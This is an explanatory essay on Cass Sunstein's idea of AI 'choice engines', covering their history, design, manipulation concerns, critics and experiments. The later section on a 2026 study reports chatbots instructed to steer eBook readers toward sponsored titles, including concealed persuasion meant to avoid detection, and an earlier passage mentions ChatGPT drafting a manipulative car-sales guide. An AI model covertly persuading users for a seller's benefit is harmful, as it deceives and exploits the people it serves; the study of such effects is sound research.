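# Choice engines: Cass Sunstein on AI tools that correct or exploit consumers' biases

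## What a choice engine is and who first proposed it

A choice engine is a tool that uses information about a person to recommend what they should choose. Someone shopping for a laptop might enter a price limit of $1,200, a maximum weight of three pounds and a minimum of eight hours of battery life, and get a short list of machines that qualify. The example comes from Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor, who argues that choice engines powered by artificial intelligence could help people avoid costly mistakes while leaving the decision to them. He also warns that a seller could build the same kind of tool to profit from those mistakes.

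Sunstein (2024), in *Brave New World?*, defines choice engines as tools, typically online, that take some information from people about themselves and their preferences and then recommend one or more choices. They don't have to use AI. A choice engine can follow a fixed rule, such as showing laptops X, Y and Z, in that order, to buyers with characteristics A, B and C because similar buyers usually prefer them in that order. A pet-food company's online dog-breed selector fits the definition, and so does a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and today's shopping assistants. In 2024 Sunstein told ChatGPT that he lived in a suburban house and liked large dogs, and it returned eight breeds, including the golden retriever and the Rottweiler. He called the answer excellent, but he already knew a lot about dogs and was comparing the list with his own taste. Someone who needed the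 advice would have a harder time telling a good list from a bad one.

### The terms of the argument

Sunstein's argument uses terms from behavioral economics, the study of how people's decisions depart from perfectly rational ones. *Choice architecture* is the way someone presents options, including their order, the default and the labels. In *Nudge*, Thaler and Sunstein (2008) define a *nudge* as any feature of choice architecture that predictably changes behavior without forbidding an option or significantly changing people's economic incentives. It must also be easy and cheap to avoid. Putting fruit at eye level counts as a nudge. *Libertarian paternalism* is the policy of steering people toward choices that would improve their own lives while leaving them free to choose otherwise.

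The mistake Sunstein discusses most is *present bias*, which means discounting the future more than any reasonable discount rate can explain. Suppose a fuel-efficient car costs $800 more than the alternative today and saves $8,000 over ten years. A buyer who thinks mostly about the sticker price will pass it up. *Harnessing AI to Combat Climate Change*, The Regulatory Review's account of Sunstein's views, gives the smaller example that some people would take $10 today over $20 in a month. Sunstein accepts that some discounting is reasonable, because people may die before the benefit arrives and money in hand can earn a return.

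The buyer who passes up the efficient car will pay more for fuel later. Sunstein calls such a cost to one's later self an *internality*. The less efficient car's emissions also harm other people, which is an *externality*. *Heterogeneity* refers to differences between people that make one intervention help some and hurt others. For example, a driver who covers few miles a year may have good reason to skip the efficient car. A tool that uses information about the driver therefore looks more attractive than a rule for everyone.

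### From RECAP to choice engines

Sunstein did not coin the term. Richard Thaler, the University of Chicago economist who wrote *Nudge* with him, was using it by 2012. The idea grew out of RECAP (Record, Evaluate and Compare Alternative Prices), a disclosure proposal in that book. As Brodi (2012) describes it in *Product Attribute Information and Product Use Information*, firms would have to disclose both how they price a product, including how a customer's use affects the total cost, and the customer's own record of past use. Neither disclosure is much use without the other; for example, a customer who does not know how much data she uses cannot find the cheapest plan from a phone company's full price list.

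In a November 2012 talk, *We Can't Do Evidence-Based Policy Without Evidence*, Thaler (2012) traced the idea to his research for a book chapter on Medicare Part D, the US prescription drug program. Each state had 25 or 30 insurance plans, and the government ran an online tool to help people pick one. Users had to type in the name of every drug they took, with no spelling help. Thaler tried to enroll a friend's mother as an exercise and gave up after two hours. He then realized that after the program's first year the government already knew which drugs each person was taking, and that this year's drugs are a very good forecast of next year's, so the data could go straight to the tool.

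The Obama administration took up the approach under the name *smart disclosure*. Sunstein then ran the White House office that oversees federal regulation and was responsible for explaining the policy to the agencies. *Informing Consumers through Smart Disclosure* (Sunstein, 2011) defined it as the timely release of complex information in standardized, machine-readable formats that enable consumers to make informed decisions. A scanned form would not qualify, because software cannot readily compare scans. Sunstein expected third parties to turn the data into comparison sites and phone apps, but he did not call these choice engines.

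Officials met to discuss the policy in March 2012. The draft agenda in the White House and National Archives' *Informing Consumers through Smart Disclosure* (2012) lists Sunstein for the opening remarks and Thaler for a keynote. Two days before the meeting, the organizers emailed everyone who had registered. The email described a deliberately unappetizing default lunch and offered a link for choosing something else. Two more pages followed, ending with the mention of a prize for anyone who had read that far. According to Thaler, 80 percent took the default lunch and 1 percent claimed the prize. The stunt had no comparison group, but the audience worked on disclosure, and it illustrated his point that hardly anyone reads the fine print.

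The term itself appears in *Smart Disclosure*, a set of slides that Thaler prepared later that year. He proposed that consumers should be able to send their usage data with one click to "third party web sites, Choice Engines", which would help them compare products. A mortgage applicant would receive a secure file instead of 50 unread pages, and the choice engine would flag dangerous features and look for alternatives suited to the applicant's income and credit score. Thaler also wrote that the services must be fair and unbiased, that their business models should be public, and that regulators might have to audit them if competition from sites that search across several choice engines was not enough.

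In a talk that November, he said that travel sites such as Expedia were already choice engines and that he wanted every market to work at least as well as the one for airline tickets. Someone had told him that Britain had 26 million different phone plans. Under his proposal, a customer's current provider would send a file of her past usage to a comparison site, which would hold every rival's prices and find the plan that suited how she used her phone. Thaler and Tucker's *Smarter information, smarter Consumers* (2013) later appeared in the *Harvard Business Review*.

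The US government was soon using the term. The National Science and Technology Council's *Smart Disclosure and Consumer Decision Making* (2013) describes choice engines as tools that help consumers make important and difficult choices. It includes tools that analyze a person's own data, which could help patients choose health coverage based on their past medical claims. Castro (2015), in *States Should Use Open Data to Empower Consumers*, called choice engines a staple of the private sector and gave the recommendation algorithms of Amazon and Netflix as examples.

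Sunstein adopted the term alongside Thaler. They wrote a new chapter on smart disclosure for *Nudge: The Final Edition*, the 2021 revision of their book, and said in the preface that widespread use of smart disclosure would allow for online decision-making tools "that we call choice engines". These tools could make many tasks as easy as finding the best route to a new restaurant. They give the example of Sunstein, who can get very sick from shellfish and should be able to search online for the foods that contain it. Three years later, in a footnote to his draft of *Brave New World?*, Sunstein wrote that the term was "not in general use". The footnote cites writing from 2018 and 2019 with similar ideas, but not Thaler's presentations.

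### What Sunstein added

Thaler's phone-plan site supplies missing information and does the arithmetic to find the cheapest plan for the customer's existing habits. Sunstein, writing from 2023 on, wanted AI to correct the chooser's errors of judgment as well. Mills, Costa and Sunstein (2023), in *AI, Behavioural Science, and Consumer Welfare*, argue that AI's ability to detect patterns will let researchers find new biases in consumer behavior, and known biases in situations where nobody had looked for them. Interventions could then fit the individual and the moment. Mills and his coauthors mention lost privacy and the manipulation of choices among the drawbacks.

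Thaler's choice engines already ran on each customer's own data, so Sunstein did not introduce personalization, but he changed its purpose. His kind of choice engine might recommend a car as the best one for a buyer who would never have seriously considered it, on the ground that she is neglecting what it will cost to run. That is a judgment about her welfare, and it makes the tool paternalistic in a way that a price comparison is not.

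Sunstein has developed the idea in several closely related works. *Choice engines and paternalistic AI* (2024) applies Thaler's term to AI tools that address inadequate information and behavioral biases, and that could save people money or time, or improve their health or safety. *AI, Reducing Internalities and Externalities*, a working paper from May 2024, adds the costs that choices impose on other people. The much longer *Brave New World?*, which he circulated in July 2024 and published in 2025, considers choice engines that the law might authorize or even require, and calls for legal safeguards against deceptive ones. *Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter of his book *Manipulation* (2025), discusses the same topics. Most recently, *Liberal AI* (2026) connects choice engines with John Stuart Mill's and Friedrich Hayek's defense of free choice.

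### Design options and degrees of paternalism

The term "choice engine" covers a wide range of products, and much of what Sunstein says about them concerns how they differ. One difference is how they present their answers. A tool for car buyers might list suitable models without ranking them, rank three as Good, Better and Best with a brief explanation, or show a single car under the heading "Best For You" and reveal the others only on request. All three leave the buyer free to pick any car on the market, but the single recommendation influences the buyer most, because a buyer in a hurry may never look further.

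The amount of information can vary too. Sunstein imagines a "Keep It Simple" version with a few facts and options, and a "Tell Me Everything" version for people who want the detail. Users could pick between them, or the AI could assign each user a version by predicting what that person would choose if well informed and free of bias. The second method is difficult because users never make the predicted choice, so their behavior cannot easily confirm or refute the prediction.

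The designer also has to decide whose costs to include in the ranking. A tool could include only the buyer's own costs, including fuel over the life of the car. It could also add the harm from greenhouse gases, using an estimate of the damage done by a ton of carbon dioxide, which Sunstein sets at $100 for simplicity. The designer might include that harm by default, include it only when the buyer asks, or show the rankings with and without it side by side. Showing both would let buyers see what it would cost them to take harm to others into account.

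Retirement saving is Sunstein's main illustration of how strongly a choice engine can steer people. Many US employers already use something close to one. They use a few facts about each employee to enroll them automatically in a particular plan, often a diversified index fund, from which the employee can opt out. Sunstein suggests choosing the plan most likely to improve the employee's well-being, given everything relevant that the employer knows. He concedes that this might be daunting, for example when the employee is a risk-averse man of fifty with two children and a salary of $150,000. But an employer can rule out many plans without knowing which one is right.

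At the mild end, an employer might offer only a menu of suitable plans with simple information about each, which Sunstein does not consider paternalistic at all. A recommendation or a default goes further if it is meant to counteract the employee's biases. In a moderately paternalistic version, an employee who wants a high-fee plan meets obstacles such as extra information, a question like "are you sure?", and several additional clicks. Sunstein calls these obstacles "light patterns", in contrast to the "dark patterns" companies use to trick customers into, say, a costly subscription. A highly paternalistic choice engine, which retains little of libertarian paternalism, forbids every plan except the one it rates best for the employee or makes the others extremely hard to get. Sunstein's claim that choice engines preserve autonomy applies to the milder versions, and defending the strictest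 one would require a separate argument for overriding people's choices.

### Manipulation, deception and open nudges

The firm that runs the plan can use the same devices for its own benefit. An employer could automatically enroll workers in a fund with high fees, or in one that is worse than another available fund in every respect, and inertia would keep many of them there. Sunstein calls choice engines that help the provider at the workers' expense "fiendish". Whether they are also manipulative depends on how they work.

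In his earlier paper *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, Sunstein counts a statement or action as manipulative when it does not "sufficiently engage" a person's ability to reflect and deliberate before choosing. He objects that manipulation fails to respect people's autonomy and dignity, and that the resulting choices may benefit the manipulator instead of the chooser.

Sunstein treats manipulation and deception as separate risks. Deception ordinarily works by giving someone a false belief, but manipulation under his definition does not require one. A sales guide he had ChatGPT write in 2024, after asking for a manipulative way to get consumers to choose an expensive car, illustrates the difference. One suggestion was to highlight the monthly payment so that the car seems more affordable than its total price would suggest. The payment can be accurate, and the buyer may still think less about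 the cost. Another suggestion was to tell customers that only a few cars were left, which would be a lie if the lot were full.

Many open nudges are easy to tell apart from both. The US fuel economy label gives buyers something to reason about by stating a car's annual fuel cost and its five-year cost or savings compared with the average vehicle. Defaults such as automatic enrollment are harder to classify. Automatic enrollment works partly because people don't get around to opting out, so it may succeed without engaging anyone's deliberation, even when the employer announces it openly and opting out takes a minute. The word "sufficiently" in the definition leaves such cases to judgment. Sunstein admits that manipulation has many shades, which he says is one reason the law rarely polices it. He also thinks the norm against manipulation can lead to serious errors when the manipulator is well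 informed and cares about the chooser's welfare. Designers of benevolent choice engines would describe themselves in those terms.

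## The theoretical case for choice engines and the objections to it

Sunstein begins his case for choice engines with the claim that missing information and present bias lead people into harmful mistakes. Governments try to correct such mistakes with labels, taxes and mandates, which treat everyone alike, including people who were already choosing well. Sunstein argues that such a policy can improve average behavior but leave people worse off overall, because it may change the wrong people's behavior or make people miserable. A choice engine with enough information about each person could help only those who needed it.

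Sunstein's evidence about averages comes from studies of labels and reports. Calorie labels are meant largely to help people who struggle with self-control, but Linda Thunström found in 2019 that they seem to affect other people more. If people who struggle with self-control order the same meal anyway and feel ashamed of it, the label has hurt them. Home energy reports, which tell households how much energy they use, save people money on average, and the average household would pay something to get them. But Hunt Allcott and Judd Kessler found in 2019 that the amount people would pay varies widely, and some would pay not to receive the reports. Graphic warnings on sugary drinks do less for people with self-control problems than for people without them, and the average person in a large 2022 study by Allcott and colleagues would have paid about $1 to avoid seeing the warnings.

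Sunstein says only that such policies might do more harm than good. He sees the same risk in automatic enrollment, because the people who benefit from a savings plan might have joined anyway, while those it leaves worse off stay in out of inertia.

### A worked example

Suppose two drivers are each choosing between two cars that differ only in price and fuel use. The efficient car costs $2,000 more. Both drivers will keep the car for ten years and can borrow or save at 4 percent, so a saving of $1 a year is worth $8.11 today.

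Driver A drives a lot and would save $400 a year on fuel with the efficient car. Those savings are worth $3,244 today, so A would be $1,244 better off after paying the car's extra $2,000 cost. But suppose A counts each discounted dollar of fuel savings as only 16 to 39 cents, the range in Gillingham, Houde and van Benthem's *Consumer Myopia in Vehicle Purchases* (2019). A then values the savings at $519 to $1,265, which is less than the extra cost, so A rejects the efficient car and misses out on the $1,244 gain.

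Driver B drives half as much as A, so B would save only $200 a year, worth $1,622 today, and is right to refuse the efficient car. A mandate that left only efficient cars on the market would make A $1,244 better off and cost B $378. The average gain would be $433 per driver, even though B loses. A choice engine that knew both drivers' mileage could recommend the efficient car to A and the cheaper one to B. It would only need to correct part of A's short-sightedness, since A would buy the efficient car after counting just 62 cents of each dollar of savings.

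The recommendation for B changes if the choice engine counts harm to other people. Suppose the efficient car would cut B's emissions by half a ton of carbon dioxide a year. At the $100 a ton that Sunstein uses for illustration, the cut is worth $50 a year, or $406 over ten years. B's fuel savings and the climate benefit add up to $2,028, which is $28 more than the efficient car's extra cost, so the choice engine recommends it. That may be the better result for society, but B is still $378 poorer, so it would be wrong to label the car "Best For You".

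A carbon tax of $100 a ton could lead B to the same car without the false label. B would pay for the emissions, so the efficient car really would be cheaper for B. Without the tax, a choice engine that steers B to that car leaves B $378 worse off and other people $406 better off. Some buyers would happily make that trade, but they need to know they are making it, which is a reason to show the rankings both with and without harm to others.

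The example also shows when a choice engine is the wrong tool. If nearly every driver were like A, a mandate would do more good than advice that drivers could ignore. Sunstein (2026) accepts in *Paternalism after behavioral economics* that the case for coercion gets stronger when all or most people err. Where people differ, he thinks nudges often have significant advantages over coercion, and where they differ but are well informed and unbiased, he sees good reason to leave them alone. The choice between a mandate and a choice engine therefore depends heavily on how many car buyers resemble A.

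### Are car buyers short-sighted?

The case for US fuel economy rules already depends largely on whether consumers make mistakes when they choose cars. In 2012 the Department of Transportation projected $633 billion in benefits from its new standards, and $529 billion of that was money drivers would save, mostly on fuel. Lower carbon dioxide emissions accounted for only $49 billion. As Sunstein acknowledges, standard economics gives no clear reason to count the drivers' savings at all, since drivers can choose efficient cars for themselves. Counting them makes sense if drivers are failing to act in their own interest.

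Gillingham and colleagues tested this using an error in official fuel economy ratings. In November 2012, after an audit by the US Environmental Protection Agency, Hyundai and Kia acknowledged that they had overstated the fuel economy of 13 models by one to six miles per gallon. The official ratings changed immediately, with no change to the cars themselves. The researchers compared the prices of these models with those of unaffected cars, before and after the correction. The affected models became about 1.2 percent cheaper, or $294, far less than the extra fuel would cost over a car's lifetime. At a 4 percent discount rate, buyers treated $1 of future fuel costs as equivalent to 16 cents on the price of a 2013 model and 39 cents on the price of a 2011 or 2012 model. Impatience alone could explain the overall result only if buyers discounted future costs at about 80 percent a year.

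The estimates do not isolate present bias, because the researchers use "myopia" for anything that makes buyers undervalue fuel savings, including mistaken beliefs and inattention. Some buyers may not have learned of the new ratings, although excluding sales from the months just after the correction barely changed the estimates. The estimates also assume that the correction changed prices and not the number of cars sold. If sales fell by 5 percent, the true figures could be up to twice as high, which would raise the higher one to as much as 78 cents.

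Most studies based on gasoline prices find less short-sightedness. They test whether cars that use a lot of fuel lose as much value as they should when gasoline prices rise. Gillingham and colleagues report that Allcott and Wozny (2014) found buyers counting roughly three quarters of future fuel costs, while Busse, Knittel and Zettelmeyer (2013) found no undervaluation. Differences in method explain part of the gap. Some earlier studies estimate buyers' valuation indirectly, from average changes in prices, sales and fuel costs. Applied to the Hyundai and Kia data, this indirect method more than doubles the estimate and, at a 6 percent discount rate, gives a range from 40 cents to just over a dollar.

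Allcott and Knittel (2017), in *Are Consumers Poorly Informed about Fuel Economy?*, ran two experiments with people shopping for a new car, one at seven Ford dealerships and one in an online panel. The final samples included 375 and 1,489 buyers respectively. Each person named the cars they were considering. The researchers then told half of those at the dealerships, and a treatment group online, what fuel for each car would cost per year and over the time they expected to own it, with comparisons such as the price of 182 gallons of milk. Months later, the researchers asked people what they had bought.

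The information had no detectable effect on the average fuel economy of the cars. With 90 percent confidence, the results ruled out an increase of more than 1.08 miles per gallon in the dealership experiment and 0.29 in the online one. The online shoppers said afterward that fuel economy mattered less to them. Ford helped fund the work but had no control over the analysis.

This result is awkward for choice engines. The shoppers received much of what a choice engine would tell them, calculated for their own driving and shortlist, and on average they bought cars that were no more efficient. Perhaps they already knew what they wanted. Or perhaps they neglected the future and information could not change that, in which case a choice engine would have to rely on its recommendation or its default, the more paternalistic parts of the design. The experiments don't show which explanation is right,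 because the researchers did not recommend a car. Sunstein's warning about averages also applies here. If some drivers like A switched to efficient cars and some like B switched away from them, average efficiency could stay the same while both groups gained.

The evidence makes it plausible that some buyers undervalue fuel savings, perhaps by a lot, but it doesn't justify assuming that a particular buyer who turns down an efficient car is making a mistake.

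### Mill, Hayek and "Liberal AI"

Even when someone is making a mistake, it does not follow that others should correct it. In "Liberal AI", Sunstein discusses John Stuart Mill and Friedrich Hayek, who both defended freedom of choice partly because of what individuals know. Mill argued that individuals know far more about their own lives than outsiders, who rely on general presumptions that may not fit the case. Hayek objected to central planning on related grounds, arguing that much useful knowledge concerns particular times and places, and that no planner has all of it.

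A fuel economy mandate has this weakness because it does not account for how little B drives. A choice engine can ask B about mileage, and might even have better records of it than B does. B also remains free to ignore its advice. Sunstein therefore thinks that AI can reduce the errors people make when they choose freely without taking away their freedom to choose, and he concludes that liberal AI "is not an oxymoron".

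Brendan McCord disagrees with Sunstein in *Brave New Nudge*, a 2026 essay for the Cosmos Institute. He accepts that choice engines could work, and says this is their greatest danger. In his view, Sunstein has taken only half of Mill's argument. Mill also thought that choosing develops judgment, and that our mental and moral powers, "like the muscular powers, are improved only by being used". Someone who accepts a good car recommendation gets a better car but no practice at weighing trade-offs. McCord thinks doing this once is harmless, but that someone who did it for every important decision for ten years would no longer be able to judge when to opt out, even though they still could.

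McCord cites three studies from 2025 as early evidence. In the first, by Bastani and colleagues, high-school students who used ChatGPT scored 48 percent higher on practice assignments and 17 percent lower on exams they took without it. Becker and colleagues found that experienced software developers worked 19 percent slower with the AI coding assistants of the time, although they believed the assistants had made them faster. Fernandes and colleagues reported that people who knew more about AI were worse at judging their own performance when they used it. None of these studies tested a choice engine. Only the first, as McCord describes it, measured what people could do after they lost the tool, and it concerned schoolwork. Students do schoolwork for the practice, whereas people buy a car to have one. Most people also buy cars too rarely to get much practice, even without help. The worry applies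 more to decisions about food, money or work, which people make often enough to get better at.

### Who decides what counts as a mistake

McCord's other objection doesn't depend on people losing skills. Sunstein wants a choice engine to recommend what a person would choose if she were well informed and free of bias, so someone has to decide which of her wishes are biases. McCord argues that the choice engine will end up deciding, and that the recommendations she follows will partly shape what she wants later. He calls this "constitutional drift". If it happens, her satisfaction with later recommendations is poor evidence that the earlier ones were right.

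Sunstein openly assumes that a rational person adds up well-being over a whole life. He grants that a person might instead see next year's self as someone else, who deserves less concern, and that on this view ignoring the future need not be irrational, but he sets the view aside. Many people would agree with his assumption, but his choice engine would apply it to everyone who used it, including those who disagree.

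A simpler objection is that an algorithm may know too little about a particular chooser's tastes and values. Sunstein concedes this, citing Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman's book *Escaping Paternalism* (2020). The calculation for Driver A, for example, assumed that A could borrow at 4 percent. If A is instead paying 20 percent on credit-card debt, the fuel savings are worth only $1,677 today, and A is right to keep the $2,000 and pay down the debt. An outside observer would see A refuse to spend the $2,000 in either case. The choice engine could ask about debt, but A might also prefer the other car's acceleration and have no idea what that is worth in dollars. More data about A would help with this objection but not with McCord's, because it would not settle whether A's impatience is a bias or a preference.

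In *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025), Philipp Koralus of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI proposes a different kind of tool. He wants AI to behave like a good philosophy tutor, who raises questions the student has overlooked and leaves the student to answer them. The aim is a judgment that would survive further relevant questions. For example, a hungry person in a hurry might sensibly order fish from a good restaurant nearby. A banner showing what is most popular today could make the same person switch out of fear of missing out, a reason that wouldn't hold up on reflection. Koralus's AI might ask A how long the car has to last and what else the $2,000 could pay for, without telling A which car is best.

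This would leave more of the judgment with the user, but the designer would still have influence through the choice of questions. Questions about fuel bills, for example, will push people toward efficient cars. Koralus recognizes that questions can manipulate too, and requires the AI to aim at helping users reach judgments they would stand by. He proposes a design but does not test whether such an AI would lead to better decisions. Allcott and Knittel's experiments give a little reason for caution. Their treatment began with questions that prompted shoppers to think about fuel costs, but it did not raise the average fuel economy of the vehicles they bought. Koralus might reply that his goal was never to change purchases.

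### How far Sunstein's replies go

Sunstein's basic reply is that people can opt out. This answers the charge of coercion, at least for the milder designs, since B can buy the cheaper car whatever the screen recommends. But it does not address McCord's worry about people who are free to refuse but have lost the ability to tell when they should. Inertia may also keep people from opting out, which would leave them unprotected.

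His second reply is personalization, a good answer to the complaint that paternalists ignore differences between people. A choice engine that has data on B's mileage avoids the mandate's mistake about B. But it still has to get that data. At a University of Pennsylvania workshop described by The Regulatory Review, Sunstein warned that "coarse" choice engines could repeat the failures of mass policies. He also conceded that some paternalism would remain. Calboli and Engelen, who studied how AI could improve government nudges, agree that AI could help identify what individuals want and so respect their goals, but they expect it to work less well in public policy than in business.

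Personalization also has a drawback that Sunstein's reply does not remove. Koralus points out that when everyone sees the same warning label, people can argue about it in public. If an AI shows each person something different, nobody knows what the others are seeing, and it becomes harder to hold the designers to account. He also asks who would buy an AI assistant that showed them gruesome warnings they disliked. He concludes that personalized versions of many existing nudges make sense only if someone other than the user largely controls the AI. In *Algorithmic Harm*, Sunstein and Bar-Gill (2026) acknowledge that personalization accounts for much of the good algorithms can do for consumers and also much of the harm, with unsophisticated consumers most at risk.

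The best reply to McCord's objection is in *Ethical Nudging* (Sunstein, 2026), which argues that some nudges promote autonomy because they let people save their limited time and attention for their most important concerns. Someone who doesn't have to compare refrigerators can think harder about whether to change jobs. Koralus accepts part of this argument. He agrees that people face too many choices to consider them all and could be paralyzed if they had to. The reply is convincing for purchases that people make rarely and don't much care about, but less so for the medical treatments and career moves on McCord's list, because those are the decisions people were meant to save their attention for. Someone who has come to trust a choice engine to pick refrigerators may well let it make those decisions too.

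## Randomized experiments on people who chose with an algorithm's advice

In late 2016, researchers in California tested a tool for choosing a Medicare drug plan. Unlike the government tool that Thaler gave up on, it imported people's prescriptions from their medical records. The tool sold nothing, and one version recommended three plans to each user. The trial predates ChatGPT by six years, but it is probably the closest anyone has come to testing a benevolent choice engine.

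### Choosing a Medicare drug plan

Bundorf, Polyakova and Tai-Seale (2019), in *How Do Humans Interact with Algorithms?*, randomly assigned 1,185 patients aged 66 to 85 from a large medical group in the Palo Alto area to three groups. The patients had 22 plans to choose from. The control group got a reminder about the enrollment period and links to public resources. The information group could use software that listed every plan with its official star rating and its estimated cost to that person, including premiums and drugs. The recommendation group could use a version that also scored each plan and marked the top three as recommended.

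The score combined only the cost estimate and the star rating, which the information group could also see, and both versions listed the plans in order of their scores. The recommendation group therefore received a judgment about the plans but no extra facts.

In the control group, 28 percent of people switched plans. Offering recommendations raised that by 8 percentage points, while offering information alone raised it by 1 point, which could easily be chance. People offered recommendations cut their expected costs by $94 more than the control group did. People offered information alone cut theirs by $59 more, a difference that could also be chance. About 39 percent of the control group were very satisfied with the process of choosing, and offering recommendations raised that by 8 points. Roughly one person in five never opened the software, so the estimated effects on those who did were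 larger, at 10 points for switching and $116 for costs. The trial was too small to show conclusively that recommendations worked better than information alone.

The paper describes these savings as monthly, but they must be annual. The average premium was only $66 a month, and the researchers put average spending in the top recommended plan at $843 a year. *Can machine-based advice help you make better financial decisions?*, a 2019 brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, gives an earlier estimate of $71 a month and projects savings of up to $680 million a year if Medicare offered the tool widely. If the $71 was also an annual figure, that projection is about twelve times too high.

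The recommendations increased the share of people who spent over an hour choosing by 8 percentage points, from 75 percent, and people who saw them used the software more intensively than those who saw only information. Bundorf said in Stanford Health Policy's *Machine-learning expert recommendations can influence Medicare Part D choice* that she had expected the opposite. These results are mild evidence against McCord's worry that advice replaces judgment, but the trial covered a single enrollment season, and he is worried about years of reliance.

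### Learning about a plan and learning what to want

Bundorf and colleagues distinguish two ways in which advice can change a choice. *Learning* means finding out what a product is like, for example that one plan would cost $300 less than another. *Interpretation* means changing how much a feature matters, for example deciding that an extra star is not worth $300. Their model treats the value of a plan to a person as a weighted sum:

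value = (weight on cost × cost) + (weight on quality × stars) + value of the brand + everything else

People can be unsure about the features, how much weight they give each one, or both. Because the recommendations added no facts, the researchers attribute any further change in behavior to the weights.

They estimated those weights from the plans people chose. People given only information chose as if an extra star were worth $740 a year, compared with $483 for those also given recommendations. The final version of the paper, *How Do Consumers Interact with Digital Expert Advice?* (2024), puts the drop at 37 percent and also finds that people would pay 14 percent less for the most popular brand.

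This reading depends on the model. In its estimates, someone who picked a plan just because the software recommended it would look like someone who had come to care less about star ratings, so the trial can't separate deference from a change of mind. The difference matters for Sunstein's test of manipulation because deference takes less reflection.

The software also weighed cost against quality in the same way for everyone and did not account for who dreaded a large bill or trusted a particular insurer. It could learn the weights from the choices of similar customers, but Bundorf and colleagues point out that this would copy those customers' mistakes. Sunstein's example of a rule that shows laptops in the order similar buyers usually prefer has the same weakness.

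A lower expected cost does not necessarily mean a better plan. The cost estimates covered only the drugs people were already taking, plus any they added, so someone who expected to need new drugs might sensibly have paid more. The researchers say they cannot measure the effect on welfare without knowing what each person truly values, and their results suggest that advice changes what people appear to value.

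### Who asked for the advice

The researchers invited 29,451 patients, and 4 percent enrolled. They used the participants' results to predict how everyone invited would respond to the recommendations. The predicted effect on switching was about 12 percentage points for those who did not enroll and 9 for those who did. The people with the largest predicted effects tended to be older and were less likely to have used their medical records online. The sample was too small to confirm that the effects differed between people.

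People who used the tool were also more inclined to shop around to begin with. Even in the control group, those who logged in to the study website were 21 percentage points more likely to switch plans than those who didn't, although the site gave them only the reminder and the links.

A choice engine can help only the people who use it, and this trial gives little reason to expect that those who need help will do so. SIEPR suggests contacting them with personalized recommendations that they don't have to go online to see. An employer or insurer could also make the recommended plan the default, but that would be more paternalistic.

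### Steering readers toward sponsored books

A company that earns money from a user's choice has a reason to build a tool that steers that choice. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) measured how far such a tool could steer people in two experiments with 2,012 regular eBook readers in the United States. They registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance. Each participant chose one book from a catalog of 5,495 real titles and expected to receive it. Of the books each person saw, the software randomly designated one in five as sponsored.

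Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the others talked to a chatbot that ran on Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro or a Chinese model (Qwen3 235b or DeepSeek v3.2). The five conditions differed in how the software promoted the sponsored books.

| Condition | How the software promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy | Change in share keeping the book after debriefing |
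|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search placement | Put them at the top of the results, without labels | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points (not significant) |
| Chat placement | Showed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Persuasion | Tried to talk people into choosing them | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 points |
| Persuasion with labels | Did the same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
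| Concealed persuasion | Tried to persuade people without their noticing | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 points |

Someone choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book 20 percent of the time. Replacing the search page with a chatbot made no significant difference unless the researchers told the chatbot to persuade. The five models did not differ significantly from one another.

Detection accuracy is the share of the books a person named as promoted that were actually sponsored. People who noticed no bias scored zero, and they accounted for most of the failures. In the persuasion condition, only 22.3 percent of people reported any bias, but those who did usually named the right books.

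In the transcripts, the chatbots praised the sponsored books, connected them to tastes the reader had mentioned, and wrote an average of 67 more words about them than about the others. They also added caveats to the other books or described them flatly. Readers were more likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot had played down the alternatives this way. Praise was not linked to their choices, perhaps because the chatbots praised nearly every sponsored book. These are only correlations, since the chatbots adapted their tactics to each conversation. The chatbots rarely made outright false claims.

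The labels may have helped a little, but more than half of the people who received a warning still chose a sponsored book. The share fell from 61.2 percent without labels to 55.5 percent with them. This drop was not statistically significant, though the data are also consistent with a drop of about ten points. The researchers collected the unlabeled data in January and the labeled data in February, so this comparison is slightly weaker than one within a single experiment.

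### What the dollar offer can show

After choosing, participants could keep their book or take $1 instead. Between 30 and 39 percent kept the book, with no significant differences between the conditions. The researchers then revealed which books had been sponsored and let everyone choose again. In the three persuasion conditions, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points, a net loss of roughly one in seven of those who had first kept it.

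Salvi and colleagues take the similar rates as a sign that the chatbots had truly convinced people. They may be right, but in every condition most people preferred a dollar to a book from a catalog where the average price was $7.40. Many may not have cared much which book they had picked, which would make them easy to steer and explain why persuasion left the rates unchanged.

The experiment is strong evidence that a chatbot can steer people's choices. Compared with neutral descriptions in the same chat window, persuasion moved about a third of participants to a sponsored book. The experiment does not show that these participants were worse off. The software chose the sponsored books at random from titles that matched the reader's request, so they were no worse on average than the rest. A real seller would promote whatever earned it the most, and the harm to buyers would depend on how much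 worse or more expensive those products were. Participants also paid nothing, so the experiment didn't test whether a chatbot could talk people into overpaying. Salvi and colleagues leave open whether the effect would extend to higher-stakes purchases, such as financial products.

### Which conditions were manipulative?

Sunstein's test is whether the influence sufficiently engages a person's capacity to reflect. The two placement conditions are mild cases. The order of the books may have influenced people without their thinking about it, but they could still compare fair descriptions, and few changed their choice. Hiding the reason for the order is closer to deception, since a reader might assume the best match came first.

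Unlabeled persuasion fits the definition better. Readers could reflect on the descriptions as much as they liked, but the chatbot had written them and had made most of the alternatives sound dull. Concealed persuasion is the clearest case, because the chatbot's messages were also meant to keep readers from noticing the persuasion. Concealed persuasion swayed fewer people than the open version, so a seller would have to give up some sales to avoid detection.

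The labeled condition is the hardest to judge, because a reader who sees the warning, discounts the sales talk and still wants the book has not been manipulated. But even with labels on the screen, detection accuracy reached only 35.1 percent. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people took the label as a fact about the book and didn't apply it to the chatbot's advice. If they are right, the influence was manipulative in Sunstein's sense even though it was disclosed.

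### Nudging people to consider others

Sunstein also wants choice engines that can account for externalities. In *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations*, Halimeh, Jannach and Müller (2026) tested something similar with 529 people choosing instant coffee or a hotel in Vienna. Participants first stated their preferences. The software then offered four options that matched those preferences about equally well. Two of the options had an environmental advantage, such as recyclable packaging or an eco-certification. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a two-sentence explanation for each option.

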